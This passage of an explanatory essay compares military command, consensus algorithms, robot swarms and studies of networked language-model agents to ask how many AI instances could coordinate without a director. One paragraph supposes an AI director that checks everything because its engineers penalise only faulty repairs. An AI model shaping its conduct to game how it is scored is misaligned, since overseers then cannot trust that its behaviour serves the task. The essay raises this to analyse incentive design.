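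Kikuchi finds that the services did this mainly because they expected China or Russia to attack their communications. The Air Force usually ran a regional air campaign from one large operations center, where staff wrote detailed orders for individual flights. A missile strike on the center, or jamming of its links, could leave aircraft across the region without direction. The Air Force also planned to spread small groups of aircraft among simple bases, which would need to keep operating if they lost contact.

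Singer and the services had different reasons for favoring delegation. Singer wants generals to delegate even when the network works, because they often understand less than they think. The services wanted units that could continue when the network failed. A commander who accepts only the services' reason may delegate in a war with China, where the network might fail, but still micromanage a raid with perfect communications.

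Missile warfare also creates a strong reason for central control. Suppose a ship can stop ten missiles at once, and three enemy ships each have six. If the three fire separately, the target stops every missile, but if all 18 missiles arrive together, eight get through. No captain can achieve this alone, however good their judgment, because how many of a ship's missiles get through depends on when the others fire.

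Kikuchi cites the naval strategist Robert Rubel, who points out that a distant headquarters may also know more about the target than the ship's captain does. When opposing ships are beyond each other's horizon, a captain may know only what distant sensors report about the enemy. The usual argument for delegation is that the person on the spot has the best information, but that is sometimes false.

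A partial answer is for commanders of equal rank to coordinate directly. The war scholar Anthony King calls this "Mission Command 2.0". If the operations center stops transmitting, the surviving units agree on timing among themselves, using the commander's intent and their last shared picture of the battlefield. This works only if the enemy hasn't also cut the links between those units.

### Whether AI frees subordinates or takes over their decisions

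Military writers disagree about how AI will affect this balance. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, expect it to support delegation. They imagine a company commander in 2028 whose software suggests where to fight, while platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give their own orders. A soldier might give a commander's intent to a swarm of machines by stating the objective, its purpose and any limits. For this to work, the algorithm would need to share the soldier's points of reference, which armies now develop through map exercises and war games.

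Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose that AI should condense data from the field and send back short, relevant guidance. They argue that more information improves decisions only up to a point. In their opening scene, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut gets one important alert about an armored column instead of hours of drone video, and requests a strike. They admit that the clearer picture may also tempt senior leaders to watch every tactical decision, and they want designers to prevent this.

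Simonetti and Tripodi expect leaders to give in to the temptation to micromanage. The commander would become less like a coach and more like a chess player moving pieces. They divide command into four steps: observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting. Automation will speed up every step except deciding, which they expect to move further toward the top because a very fast war leaves little time for discussion. Political leaders may also come to treat an AI adviser as all-knowing and ignore their experienced staff.

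Simonetti and Tripodi have the stronger case about what people will do if nobody limits them, because the history of military networks supports it. Jensen and Kwon, and Matei and Reed, mostly describe how a well-designed system could work. But Simonetti and Tripodi's forecast depends on the link to senior command surviving, and the Air Force and Navy changed their doctrine because they doubted it would.

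Better filtering also doesn't solve the problem that misled Franks. Someone, or some algorithm, must decide what is important enough to pass on. If the filter treats small groups of fighters as unimportant, the general will get a quick, clear report that omits them. The captain depends on the filter too, but he can also see what is around him.

### What would tempt an AI director

Some human motives for micromanagement would probably be weaker in an AI director. The bank's director has no early years at the front to miss and no career to protect. It also has less reason to doubt its workers' ability, since they have the same weights as the director.

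The way people judge the director could bring back the incentive to avoid blame. Suppose the bank's engineers penalize it for every faulty repair but not for the time workers spend waiting. A director trying to score well would then have an incentive to check everything, for much the same reason that the general chose the bomb. The engineers could reduce this pressure by penalizing delays too.

A director would still have a reason to intervene, because it sees reports from all over the project and sometimes does know better. But it can't easily tell when it doesn't. Suppose workers are right in 90% of cases. The director, working from summaries, would be right in 80% but believes it would be right in 95%. If it overrules a worker whenever they disagree, the share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 80%, even though the director is only trying to help. Looking more closely would improve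 its judgment, but every extra check reduces the number of instances it can serve.

When the director is right and a worker is wrong, the likely reason is that the director knows something the worker doesn't, since they are copies. The director should usually send that fact, for example that the invoice group still expects euros, rather than take over, so that the worker can combine it with what it has seen in the code. A human general can do this too, but must also consider whether the captain has the skill to use the information. The director still needs to give an order when several workers must make the same choice or act at the same moment, as the missile ships do.

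An AI director could also record each time it overruled a worker and compare the results with cases it left alone. If its interventions made things worse, the bank could change the director's instructions that day, whereas an army may need years to change its officers' habits. One of Singer's sources worried that lieutenants who always defer to distant generals will never learn to command. Instances with fixed weights don't lose their skills that way, although a worker that the director has corrected twenty times may ask permission too often for the rest of its run.

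The bank's human engineers would still have all the motives people have to micromanage. They can open any instance's log, much as a general can open a drone's video feed, and they will have to answer for a wrong bill. If engineers in three departments each send instructions straight to the same instance, it will be like the Marine with three orders, and the director may not know those instructions exist.

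## Reaching agreement through neighbours: consensus and flocking

Military units that lose contact with headquarters must agree among themselves on matters such as timing, even though each may be able to reach only a few others. Engineers who design sensor networks and groups of vehicles face the same problem, and they usually solve it with a consensus rule, under which each unit repeatedly moves its value part of the way toward its neighbors' values. A unit can be a robot, a sensor or a program, and its neighbors are the units it can communicate with, however far away.

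Suppose three of the bank's instances have set a program's waiting time to 10, 30 and 80 seconds. The second instance can exchange messages with the other two, but the first and third can't reach each other. At each step, every instance moves its setting toward each neighbor's by a fifth of the gap between them. The first goes up by 4 seconds, to 14, and the third comes down by 10, to 70. The second goes down by 4 and up by 10, to 36. One step later the settings are 18.4, 38.4 and 63.2. The total stays at 120 because each link raises one setting by as much as it lowers the other. The three settings approach 40, the average of their starting values, although the first and third instances never see each other's settings.

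### How the network sets the speed

In continuous time, unit i changes its value xᵢ at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ),

where the sum covers its neighbors j and every link has a weight of 1. For the whole group this becomes dx/dt = −Lx, where L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network. To build it, take D, which has each unit's number of links on the diagonal, and subtract A, which has a 1 for every linked pair. The rows of L for the three instances are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

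The eigenvalues of L are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement fade. Here they are 0, 1 and 3, where 0 corresponds to full agreement, which doesn't change. The three instances start at −30, −10 and +40 relative to their average, which is the sum of two patterns, (−35, 0, +35) and (+5, −10, +5). With a step size of 1/5, the first pattern shrinks by 20% per step and the second by 60%, so before long almost all the remaining disagreement is between the two ends.

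The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, called the algebraic connectivity of the network, therefore determines how long full agreement takes. The slowest disagreement shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ₂t), so it falls to about 37% of its initial size after 1/λ₂ time units. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2004) established the direct connection between algebraic connectivity and the speed of agreement, and extended the concept of algebraic connectivity to networks with one-way links.

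The table compares three ways to connect 1,000 units, again with a weight of 1 on every link. In a ring, each unit has two neighbors. In a star, one hub connects to all the others. In a complete network, every unit connects to every other.

| Network | Links | λ₂ | Time for the slowest disagreement to fall to 37% | Largest eigenvalue | Largest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 25,000 | 4 | 0.39 |
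| Star | 999 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0016 |
| Complete | 499,500 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0016 |

The ring is slow to reach agreement because its longest-lasting disagreement has one half of the circle above the average and the other half below. Values change so gradually around the circle that each unit's value is almost exactly halfway between those of its two neighbors and hardly moves.

The star has one fewer link than the ring but agrees 25,000 times as fast. If its hub fails, however, the other 999 units can't reach one another. A ring that loses a unit becomes a chain, which still reaches agreement but takes about four times as long. The complete network is fast and doesn't depend on a hub, but each unit has to track 999 others.

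A few shortcuts can provide much of the speed without a hub. In *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) simulated 100 units with 300 links. Replacing some links between near neighbors with random long-distance ones made the group agree about 22 times as fast. A network with only near-neighbor links needed 1,000 links to match that. They also report that for 1,000 units with ten links each, a "small-world" network rewired this way can have a λ₂ more than 1,500 times that of a regular one. Using my formula for the regular network, I estimate that the slowest disagreement would fade in about 460 time units there and in less than a third of a unit in the small-world network.

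### Delay and hubs

The last column of the table concerns stale information. If every message takes the same time τ to arrive, Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the units reach the average only when

τ < π/(2λₙ),

where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue. With a longer delay, units go on correcting gaps that they have already closed. They overshoot, correct the overshoot too late, and swing further each time. A hub is especially prone to this because it adds up corrections from 999 neighbors at once. Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that engineers who want consensus should avoid giving any unit a very large number of links.

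Engineers can also make a network tolerate more delay by reducing the weight of each link. The star and the complete network would need link weights of 1/250 to tolerate as much delay as the ring. The slowest disagreement would then take about 250 time units to fade in the star and 0.25 in the complete network, ignoring the effect of the delay itself. The star would still be 100 times as fast as the ring, but it would take 1,000 times as long as the complete network.

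The limit applies to a rule in which each unit's information about itself is as out of date as its information about its neighbors. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) explains that most work on delayed consensus assumes this. The assumption may seem odd for AI instances, since one of the bank's instances knows its own current setting and could compare its neighbors' old settings with that. *Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* (Proskurnikov and Calafiore, 2023) describes averaging rules that reach agreement however large the delays are, as long as the delays have some upper bound. But Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that using current values for oneself and old ones for others generally changes the group's average. The instances would still agree, but possibly on a value other than 40 seconds.

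### Flocks and changing neighbors

Birds in a flock constantly change neighbours. In 1987, the computer animator Craig Reynolds simulated leaderless flocks in which each bird followed three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of nearby birds and stay close to them. In 1995, the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues studied a simpler model that kept only the matching rule. Points move across a plane at the same speed, and each repeatedly changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. In their simulations, all the points could end up moving in the same direction.

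A single λ₂ can't explain this, since the network changes as the points move and may sometimes split into separate pieces. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that the headings converge even as links come and go, provided that time can be divided into stretches of limited length and the links that appear during each stretch together connect everyone. Two of the bank's groups could therefore work separately all day and still come to agree if they exchanged settings each evening.

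The theorem doesn't determine what they would agree on. The final value lies within the range of the starting values, but it depends on which links appeared when. Even on a fixed network, this kind of averaging gives more influence to units with more links. In a star of 1,000 units, a hub that only passes messages along and averages like the others still partly directs the group, because its starting value counts for a third of the result and each other unit's counts for less than a thousandth.

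Birds that only match headings can still collide or drift apart. Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas added forces of attraction and repulsion to the alignment rule in *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents, Part I* (2003). They showed that, with a fixed set of links, the group stays together, avoids collisions and settles on a common heading.

### When everyone agrees with their neighbors but not with the group

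These results leave out random disturbances, which matter more as a group grows. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2012) studied large formations in which each unit responds only to its neighbors, and found that a line of vehicles can't move like a solid object. According to a summary from UC Santa Barbara, local feedback controls small-scale disturbances well but not large-scale ones. Each driver can keep roughly the right distance from the next car while the whole column slowly stretches and bunches up.

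The problem is easy to calculate for the ring. Suppose each unit's value also gets independent random pushes, with a variance of 1 per unit of time. Neighbors then typically differ by about 0.7, whether the ring has 100 units or 10,000, so no unit could tell from its neighbors that it had drifted far from the group average. A unit's typical distance from that average is 2.0 in a ring of 100, 6.5 in a ring of 1,000 and 20 in a ring of 10,000.

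Local feedback works much better in networks with more dimensions, because a disturbance can even out along many paths. On a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect, the typical distance from the average grows only from about 0.5 with 100 units to 0.6 with 10,000. In three dimensions, it stops growing. Real vehicles are harder to control than these units because they have momentum.

Better memory wouldn't generally remove the limit. Tegling, Mitra and colleagues found in *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks* that letting each controller store one extra quantity gives similar results in large networks. The exception is when a unit can measure its own state accurately against a fixed reference. Suppose each unit in the ring is also pulled toward a known target, a tenth as strongly as it is pulled toward one neighbor. Its typical distance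 from the target is then about 0.9, however large the ring is.

AI instances often have such a reference. If the bank's instances learned the intended waiting time only from one another's notes, they could drift a long way without any two neighbors noticing a difference. Letting each instance check the written specification now and then would prevent most of this drift, provided they read it correctly.

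Starlings keep large flocks together although each bird responds to only a few neighbors, about seven in earlier observations. In *Starling flock networks manage uncertainty in consensus at low cost*, Young, Scardovi and colleagues (2013) used recorded positions of wild birds to work out how well flocks would resist uncertainty if each bird followed more or fewer neighbors. Following six or seven gave the best balance between group cohesion and individual effort. Young and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced the evolution of flocking, though an efficient number could have arisen for other reasons.

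This doesn't contradict the finding about lines of vehicles, because a starling flock has depth as well as length. Young told The Daily Princetonian (2013) that flat groups, such as fish in very shallow water, need more neighbours than thick ones. Seven neighbours is therefore not a general rule for AI instances, whose networks may not resemble a flock. But a unit can contribute to a coherent group without following everyone, if the links suit the group's shape.

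### Language-model agents on networks

Language-model agents exchange arguments rather than numbers, so they might not follow a theory of averaging. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, and each saw only its neighbors' messages. Another model scored how favorable each message was.

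If the slowest-fading disagreement keeps a share μ of its size each round, the theory predicts that it will halve in ln 2/(−ln μ) rounds, which is about three rounds for the 80% in the bank's chain of three instances. The measured times closely matched this formula. But the theory's forecasts of whether a group would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, about as good as guessing. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin and in favor of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

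Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's view, then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000. A unit that averages always stays between its old value and its neighbors' values. The models often went outside that range, and when two views were far apart, they moved away from the other agent's view in 5% to 24% of cases. Populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims regardless of the network. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the differences in final belief.

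In smaller groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so frontier models may drift less or in other directions. But greater size didn't always help, since one model with 7 billion parameters accepted false claims that a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family rejected.

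In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word, using recorded patterns of choice from four models. Their results mostly agree with Dhayalkar's about outcomes. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. The network had more effect on speed. For one model, agreement was up to 12 times slower when each agent had only four neighbors than in a complete network. With 16 neighbors it was never more than 1.8 times slower, so the bank would gain little from connecting everyone. A second model didn't follow this pattern and sometimes reached agreement faster on sparse networks.

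Hubs also made established agreements easier to overturn. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word. On the network with the largest hubs, these agents typically had to make up 16% of the population to convert the rest if they were placed at random, 35% if they had the fewest links, and 3% if they were the hubs. A factual belief may be harder to change than an arbitrary word. When Dhayalkar made 10% of a population insist on the truth, this moved the average belief by no more than 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement.

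A hub that combines answers can still be useful. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared a chain, a star and a mesh of language-model agents. The star agreed fastest because a judge at its center combined the others' answers, although the theory had predicted that the mesh would be fastest. The star was also the most sensitive to disturbances.

The network still matters with stronger models when agents have competing incentives. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had 36 copies of a model choose between red and blue. The copies earned nothing unless all 36 agreed, but half would earn slightly more from red and half from blue. Six open models agreed in only 7.6% of games, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180. Its copies gave up their preferred colour more readily and told their neighbours more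 about what others were choosing. But they never agreed in the 30 games where they couldn't send messages and were arranged in nine tight groups of four with few links between groups. A group whose members have all chosen the same colour has little reason to change, even if the next group has chosen the other.

### What agreement leaves undone

Consensus removes differences between units, whether or not the value they settle on is right. If a thousand instances misread the same sentence in the specification, they agree from the start, so the rule has nothing to correct. A single faulty unit can also mislead a group. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that if one unit never changes its value, all the others eventually adopt it, and if two such units have different values, the group can't agree.

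Full agreement can be a mistake even when every value is accurate. In the earlier waiting-time example, where the two programs needed settings of 2 and −1, adopting the average, 0.5, would give a loss of 4.5, which is worse than the 3.5 the instances achieved with separate information.

The average is still useful if the instances treat it as information instead of an instruction. With the coupling of 1 used there, each instance's best setting is a third of its own program's need plus two thirds of the average. This gives settings of 1 and 0, the same as with full information. The two instances could run the consensus rule to find the average, and then each could adjust for what it knows about its own program.

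Other choices have no useful middle option. A function can return an amount in euros or in whole cents, but a unit halfway between them would be wrong for everyone. The instances would have to vote or follow a convention.

Averaging also doesn't decide who does what. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe two partial exceptions. Processors can use a consensus rule to even out their workloads by passing tasks from busy neighbours to idle ones. The bank's instances could do this with spelling corrections, but the rule wouldn't determine which instance should repair the payments code. Vehicles can also hold different positions in a formation if each aims for a set distance from its neighbours rather than for the same place, but someone has to choose those distances first, which means assigning the positions.

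A network that helps a group agree may make it harder for members to choose differently from their neighbors. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which everyone on a network had to choose the same color. Groups succeeded in 20 of 27 games on networks with hubs, compared with 11 of 27 on random networks. When players instead had to choose a different color from each neighbor, groups succeeded in only 6 of 12 games on networks with hubs, compared with 19 of 20 on small-world networks. There were few games, and the comparison networks differed between the two tasks. Still, the result makes sense, since a player at a hub can spread one color quickly but has many neighbors whose colors they must avoid.

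## What robot swarms have shown about doing without a leader

Averaging can't assign each unit a place, but robots have done this with a few more local rules. In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard got 1,024 small robots to form shapes on a table with no robot in charge. Other researchers have since flown drones together outdoors without a leader. But people always settle something beforehand, such as the shape or the destination, so it takes care to work out how much the robots decided.

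### A thousand robots form a shape

The robots, called Kilobots, are about three centimeters wide and shuffle on two vibrating motors. They exchange infrared messages with others up to 10 centimeters away. A Kilobot can estimate how far away a neighbor is from the strength of the signal, but it can't tell in which direction.

Every robot has the same program and the same picture of the shape. The robots start packed together, and a person places four specially programmed "seed" robots beside them to mark where the shape should go. The swarm then works like this:

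1. The seeds send out a number, which goes up by one each time a robot passes it on. Each robot therefore learns roughly how many steps it is from the seeds.
2. By comparing its number with its neighbors' numbers, a robot works out whether it is on the outer edge of the group. Robots on the edge set off at random times, because identical robots would otherwise all leave together and get in each other's way.
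3. A moving robot follows the edge of the group until it reaches the seeds. There it works out its own position from robots that already know theirs.
4. It checks this position against the picture. Once inside the shape, it keeps going until it is about to leave the shape again or is next to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stops for good, and later arrivals can use it as a reference point.

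The third step needs at least three reference robots that aren't in a straight line. Suppose a robot is 5 centimeters from a robot at (0, 0) and 5 centimeters from one at (6, 0). It could be at (3, 4) or at (3, −4). If it is also 5 centimeters from a third robot at (0, 8), it must be at (3, 4).

The full swarm formed two shapes, taking about 12 hours for each, or 42 seconds per robot. Smaller groups ran 11 more trials. Every trial produced the right shape without human help, although the results were slightly warped.

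With a thousand Kilobots running for hours, some motors jammed and some robots got pushed out of position. A Kilobot has no sensor for either fault, but it can detect that its distance from a neighbor isn't changing as it should. A stuck robot can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. Slow robots also caused traffic jams, which idealized mathematical models of swarms don't predict.

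People supplied the program, the picture and the seeds. They also started the robots, and could do so for all 1,024 with a single command, according to Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want*. The robots decided which of them went where, and when. If someone had loaded the wrong picture, the robots would have built the wrong shape just as reliably, because they couldn't detect a mistake in the picture by checking their distances from each other.

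### Drones that fly together

Drones have much less time than Kilobots to correct a mistake. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues describe flying 30 drones at the same height inside a square 200 to 260 meters wide. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity and calculated its own course from the broadcasts it received. The flights lasted 10 to 15 minutes at 4 to 8 meters per second, and no drones collided.

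The drones avoided collisions and matched velocities, as in Reynolds's simulated flocks, but drones that were far apart could differ more in velocity because they still had time to brake. Virtual walls kept the flock together by turning back any drone that reached them. The flock often flew back and forth along the diagonal of the square or in circles around the square, although nobody had programmed either pattern.

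Drones typically received only 40% to 80% of the messages from others nearby. When a neighbor's message didn't arrive, a drone assumed that the neighbor had kept its last known velocity. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 meters, so a drone had its best information about the neighbors it was most likely to hit.

Stale information became a problem at higher speeds. At 32 meters per second, a one-second-old position report can be wrong by 32 meters. In simulations at that speed with a one-second delay, drones came within three meters of each other an average of 3.5 times per flight. These near misses disappeared when the delay was shorter and the radio range was long enough.

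No drone was in charge, but the swarm relied on a lot that was supplied centrally. The drones got their positions from satellites, and the walls and obstacles were already in their software. All the drones also used the same 11 settings for things like how strongly to avoid each other. To find good settings for one flying speed, a supercomputer tried 15,000 combinations, each in a ten-minute simulated flight, for a total of more than 100 days of flying. The researchers then adjusted the results for safety. The drones could decide locally during flight because a central process had already worked out good rules for them.

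Drone light shows are much larger, but the drones decide far less for themselves. By 2018, Intel and the Chinese company EHang had each flown more than 1,000 drones, which either followed paths programmed for each drone or received commands from a central controller. Central planning suits a show because the designers know the picture and the airspace in advance. But if wind pushes a drone off a preset path, its neighbors won't move out of the way.

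Several of the same researchers later flew a larger group of drones that did make way for one another. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023), 100 drones with separate goals avoided one another without a central controller. The team also simulated 2,500 drones and considered money, not technology, the limit on real flights. A large flock may be harder to coordinate than large traffic, because when a flock reaches a wall, the drones in front have to turn while those behind press forward, as in a human crowd.

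In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew a swarm of drones without satellite navigation. The ten palm-sized drones found their way through a bamboo forest using depth cameras and onboard computers, according to ScienceAlert. They also avoided each other in heavy traffic and followed a person. Enrica Soria, a roboticist who wasn't involved, told the news agency AFP that no swarm had flown successfully in such an unstructured outdoor setting before. Earlier swarms had flown in open space or had been programmed with the obstacles' positions.

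*EGO-Swarm* (2020), an earlier system from the same laboratory, planned routes in a similar way. Each drone looks for a smooth path and gives a worse score to paths that pass too close to a tree or another drone. Each plans on its own schedule, without waiting for a common signal. In the forest, the researchers supplied the planning program and the task, but the drones had to find the obstacles themselves.

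### Swarms with a temporary leader

Leaderless swarms are hard to program because an engineer writes rules for individual robots and often has to find out by trial and error how the group will behave. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) think this is one reason so few swarms have left the laboratory. They designed a swarm that forms its own hierarchy under a temporary leader, called the brain.

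Each robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two robots meet, each tries to recruit the other, and they compare their groups' scores. The robot whose group has the lower score joins the other and brings along any robots below it. As groups merge, they form a tree with one brain at the top. Robots send reports of what they see up the tree and instructions down it.

Robots communicate only with others nearby, so the brain doesn't have to deal with every member directly. They also keep some freedom to act locally. A robot that meets an obstacle can give its instructions less weight until it has steered clear.

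The scores are random by default, but they can be set so that the best-informed robot takes charge. In one mission, the group had to pass through the wider of two openings in a wall. Once a robot knew where both sides of an opening were, it left its parent and set its score according to the opening's width. The others regrouped around the robot that had found the wider opening. Hill and Niemi wanted armies to connect each decision to whoever understands it best, and these robots did so automatically.

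Zhu and colleagues tested four kinds of mission with eight real robots, some flying and some on wheels. The robots also narrowed their formation to fit between walls and sent a party to fetch a missing robot. They completed every trial, as did simulated groups of up to 65 robots.

A programmer could write these missions almost as if programming a single robot, and could combine behaviors that are hard to combine in a leaderless swarm. It is less clear how much faster or more accurate the robots became. Zhu and colleagues compared their positioning errors with a theoretical minimum, not with the errors of a leaderless swarm on the same missions.

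The design also has a limit on size. In simulations where the robots only had to form a single group, swarms of up to 125 robots always finished in time. About 5% of trials with 125 to 220 robots ran out of time, as did about 20% of those with 220 to 250. Each robot positions itself relative to another, so errors can build up along the tree, a little like the stretching and bunching in a long column of cars. The brain wasn't overloaded, since no robot had to send more than 0.6 kilobytes of messages per step.

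If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues the same mission and formation. It can do this because every robot runs the same program and receives updates about the plan from the robots above it. A robot that loses contact with its parent becomes a brain itself and keeps the robots below it. In simulations where each of 65 robots had up to a two-in-three chance of failing, the surviving group carried on. When the whole swarm lost communication for 30 seconds, it regrouped and never left more than three robots behind.

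Some losses were harder to repair. The wheeled robots relied on the flying robots' cameras to locate themselves. When a flying robot failed in the real trials, some of the wheeled robots below it lost contact with the group, and promoting another robot couldn't replace the lost camera view. Similarly, a standby director could take over the bank's plan but couldn't recover what a crashed instance had learned about the billing code but hadn't written down.

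### Swarms in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent field tests and military systems are more realistic than these experiments, but many are less decentralized than they sound. A drone can fly without a human pilot and still be controlled by a central computer. *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation* reports field experiments from 2025 in which drones searched for targets partly hidden by plants. The swarm needed equipment to transmit and process 70 to 120 megabits of video and other data per second, and to control all the drones in sync. *Drone swarm strategy for the detection and tracking of occluded targets*, an earlier simulation study of a similar method, describes its approach as centralized.

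The war in Ukraine has led people to use "swarm" even more loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that a hundred drones on preset routes are only a large salvo. In a swarm, the drones share information, reassign targets after losses and change their behavior as a group. By this standard, Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are mostly salvos. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which hit Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, was also a salvo, and it succeeded because of human planning during 18 months of preparation.

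Ukraine also uses systems that leave more to software. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes one that delivers cargo at the front, and reports that a battalion using it doubled its deliveries within a month. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) reports that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, so they have an interest in promoting them, and the figure doesn't show how many missions involved drones coordinating with each other.

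The company Shield AI tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma with two types of drone. According to the company's announcement, reported in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), one drone flew high and relayed messages to faster attack drones when jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground.

| System | Number of drones | What the drones decide | What people or a central program decide |
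|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed raids | Hundreds | Very little | Targets and routes |
| Ukrainian cargo flights | A group with one operator | How to stay on course without GPS | One program plans all the routes. The operator picks the area and flies the last few minutes by hand. |
| Swarmer's Styx | 3, 8 or up to 25 in current combat groups | Who scouts and who strikes, and how to adjust to losses | The mission, the target area and whether to attack |
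| Hivemind test | A small mixed team | Routes, and which drone takes which target | The overall plan, plus updates during the flight |

In these cases, the largest groups make the fewest decisions of their own. Militarnyi finds that neither side in the war has combined large numbers with real coordination among drones. The Kilobots combined both, but on a flat table with no enemy.

The military systems are also meant to let each commander control more drones, not to do without a commander. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit assigned a whole five-bomber raid to one operator because it was short of people. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can't make up for bad intelligence. If the target information is wrong, a well-coordinated group will act on it faster, and once jamming begins there may be no chance to send a correction.

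### What simple robots can teach about AI instances

The Kilobots are good evidence that a thousand identical units can complete a joint task without anyone directing them, even with poor sensors and no view of the whole. AI instances are far more capable than Kilobots, so lack of ability shouldn't prevent them from doing something similar. But the Kilobots' task was unusually easy to divide, because any robot could fill any place in the shape and each needed to know only about its immediate surroundings. The bank's currency problem is harder because a change to one function can affect programs that its editor has never seen.

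The bank could still borrow the idea of seeds. Its engineers would convert one file to cents and mark it as done. An instance could then convert a file only if that file exchanged amounts with one already converted, and would add a translation step wherever the new file exchanged amounts with files still in euros. The conversion would spread without a director, and amounts would match between converted and unconverted files.

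However, this would be slow for much the same reason that the Kilobots were slow. If the farthest file is 50 links from the first and each conversion takes ten minutes, the job takes more than eight hours, no matter how many instances the bank has. If a director set a common switching time, the instances could prepare all the files at once.

The way Kilobots catch faults could also work for copies of an AI. A Kilobot can help detect a neighbor's jammed motor because it is in a different position, even though both run the same program. An instance reading the invoice code might catch an error that an identical instance missed while editing the payments code.

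Fixed rules make swarms easier to trust. Rubenstein's team could prove that the Kilobots' algorithm forms the right shape, and Vásárhelyi's could simulate thousands of flights before takeoff. The earlier experiments on networks showed that language-model agents are much less predictable, so we can infer little about instances that persuade one another in words from a proof about robots that follow a few equations.

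*EgoSwarm* (2026) uses demonstrations by groups of people, rather than hand-written rules, to train real robots to work together. The robots pass objects to each other, carry loads together and handle large flexible objects. Because they learn their behavior, they are a closer comparison for AI instances than rule-based robots are, but people still give them their tasks.

The biggest difference between Kilobots and language-model instances is that a Kilobot can't misunderstand its goal, because the goal is a picture. Rubenstein said in National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that he eventually wanted robots that could reach water and form a bridge, as fire ants do, without being given a picture of one. He called this "a whole other level of intelligence". Language-model instances can already work out from a stated purpose that they need something like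 a bridge. But forty instances each doing this might start bridges in forty different places. The Kilobots never had this problem because someone else chose the shape and placed the seeds.

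## Conventions learned together and used apart

If forty instances each decide to build a bridge, they can all pick the same site without being told where to build, as long as they already share a rule such as starting at the northernmost suitable spot. Starting at the southernmost would work just as well if they all did it. A rule like this is a convention, which works because everyone follows it, even though other rules would be equally good. Instances with enough shared conventions could act locally and still have their work fit together. They could get these conventions from training, from written instructions or from dealing with each other.

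### What makes a rule a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition in his 1969 book *Convention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They like both restaurants equally and only care about meeting. If they have always gone to Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again. For Lewis, a pattern of behavior in a recurring situation is a convention when:

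1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all follow it, as long as all but one already do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer all to follow, if all but one already did.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions.

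Copies with the same goal easily meet the conditions about preferences. The condition about expectations is harder to meet, because an instance that sees only its own context may have no evidence of which rule the others follow.

The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing it has an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. An AI model could easily be in the same position, because training can give it a habit without teaching it that other habits would have worked.

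*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the standard one, and extends it to coordination between a person's past and future selves. The bank's instances need such conventions too. When an instance leaves notes for its replacement, both have to use the same abbreviations.

### Training with a director, working without one

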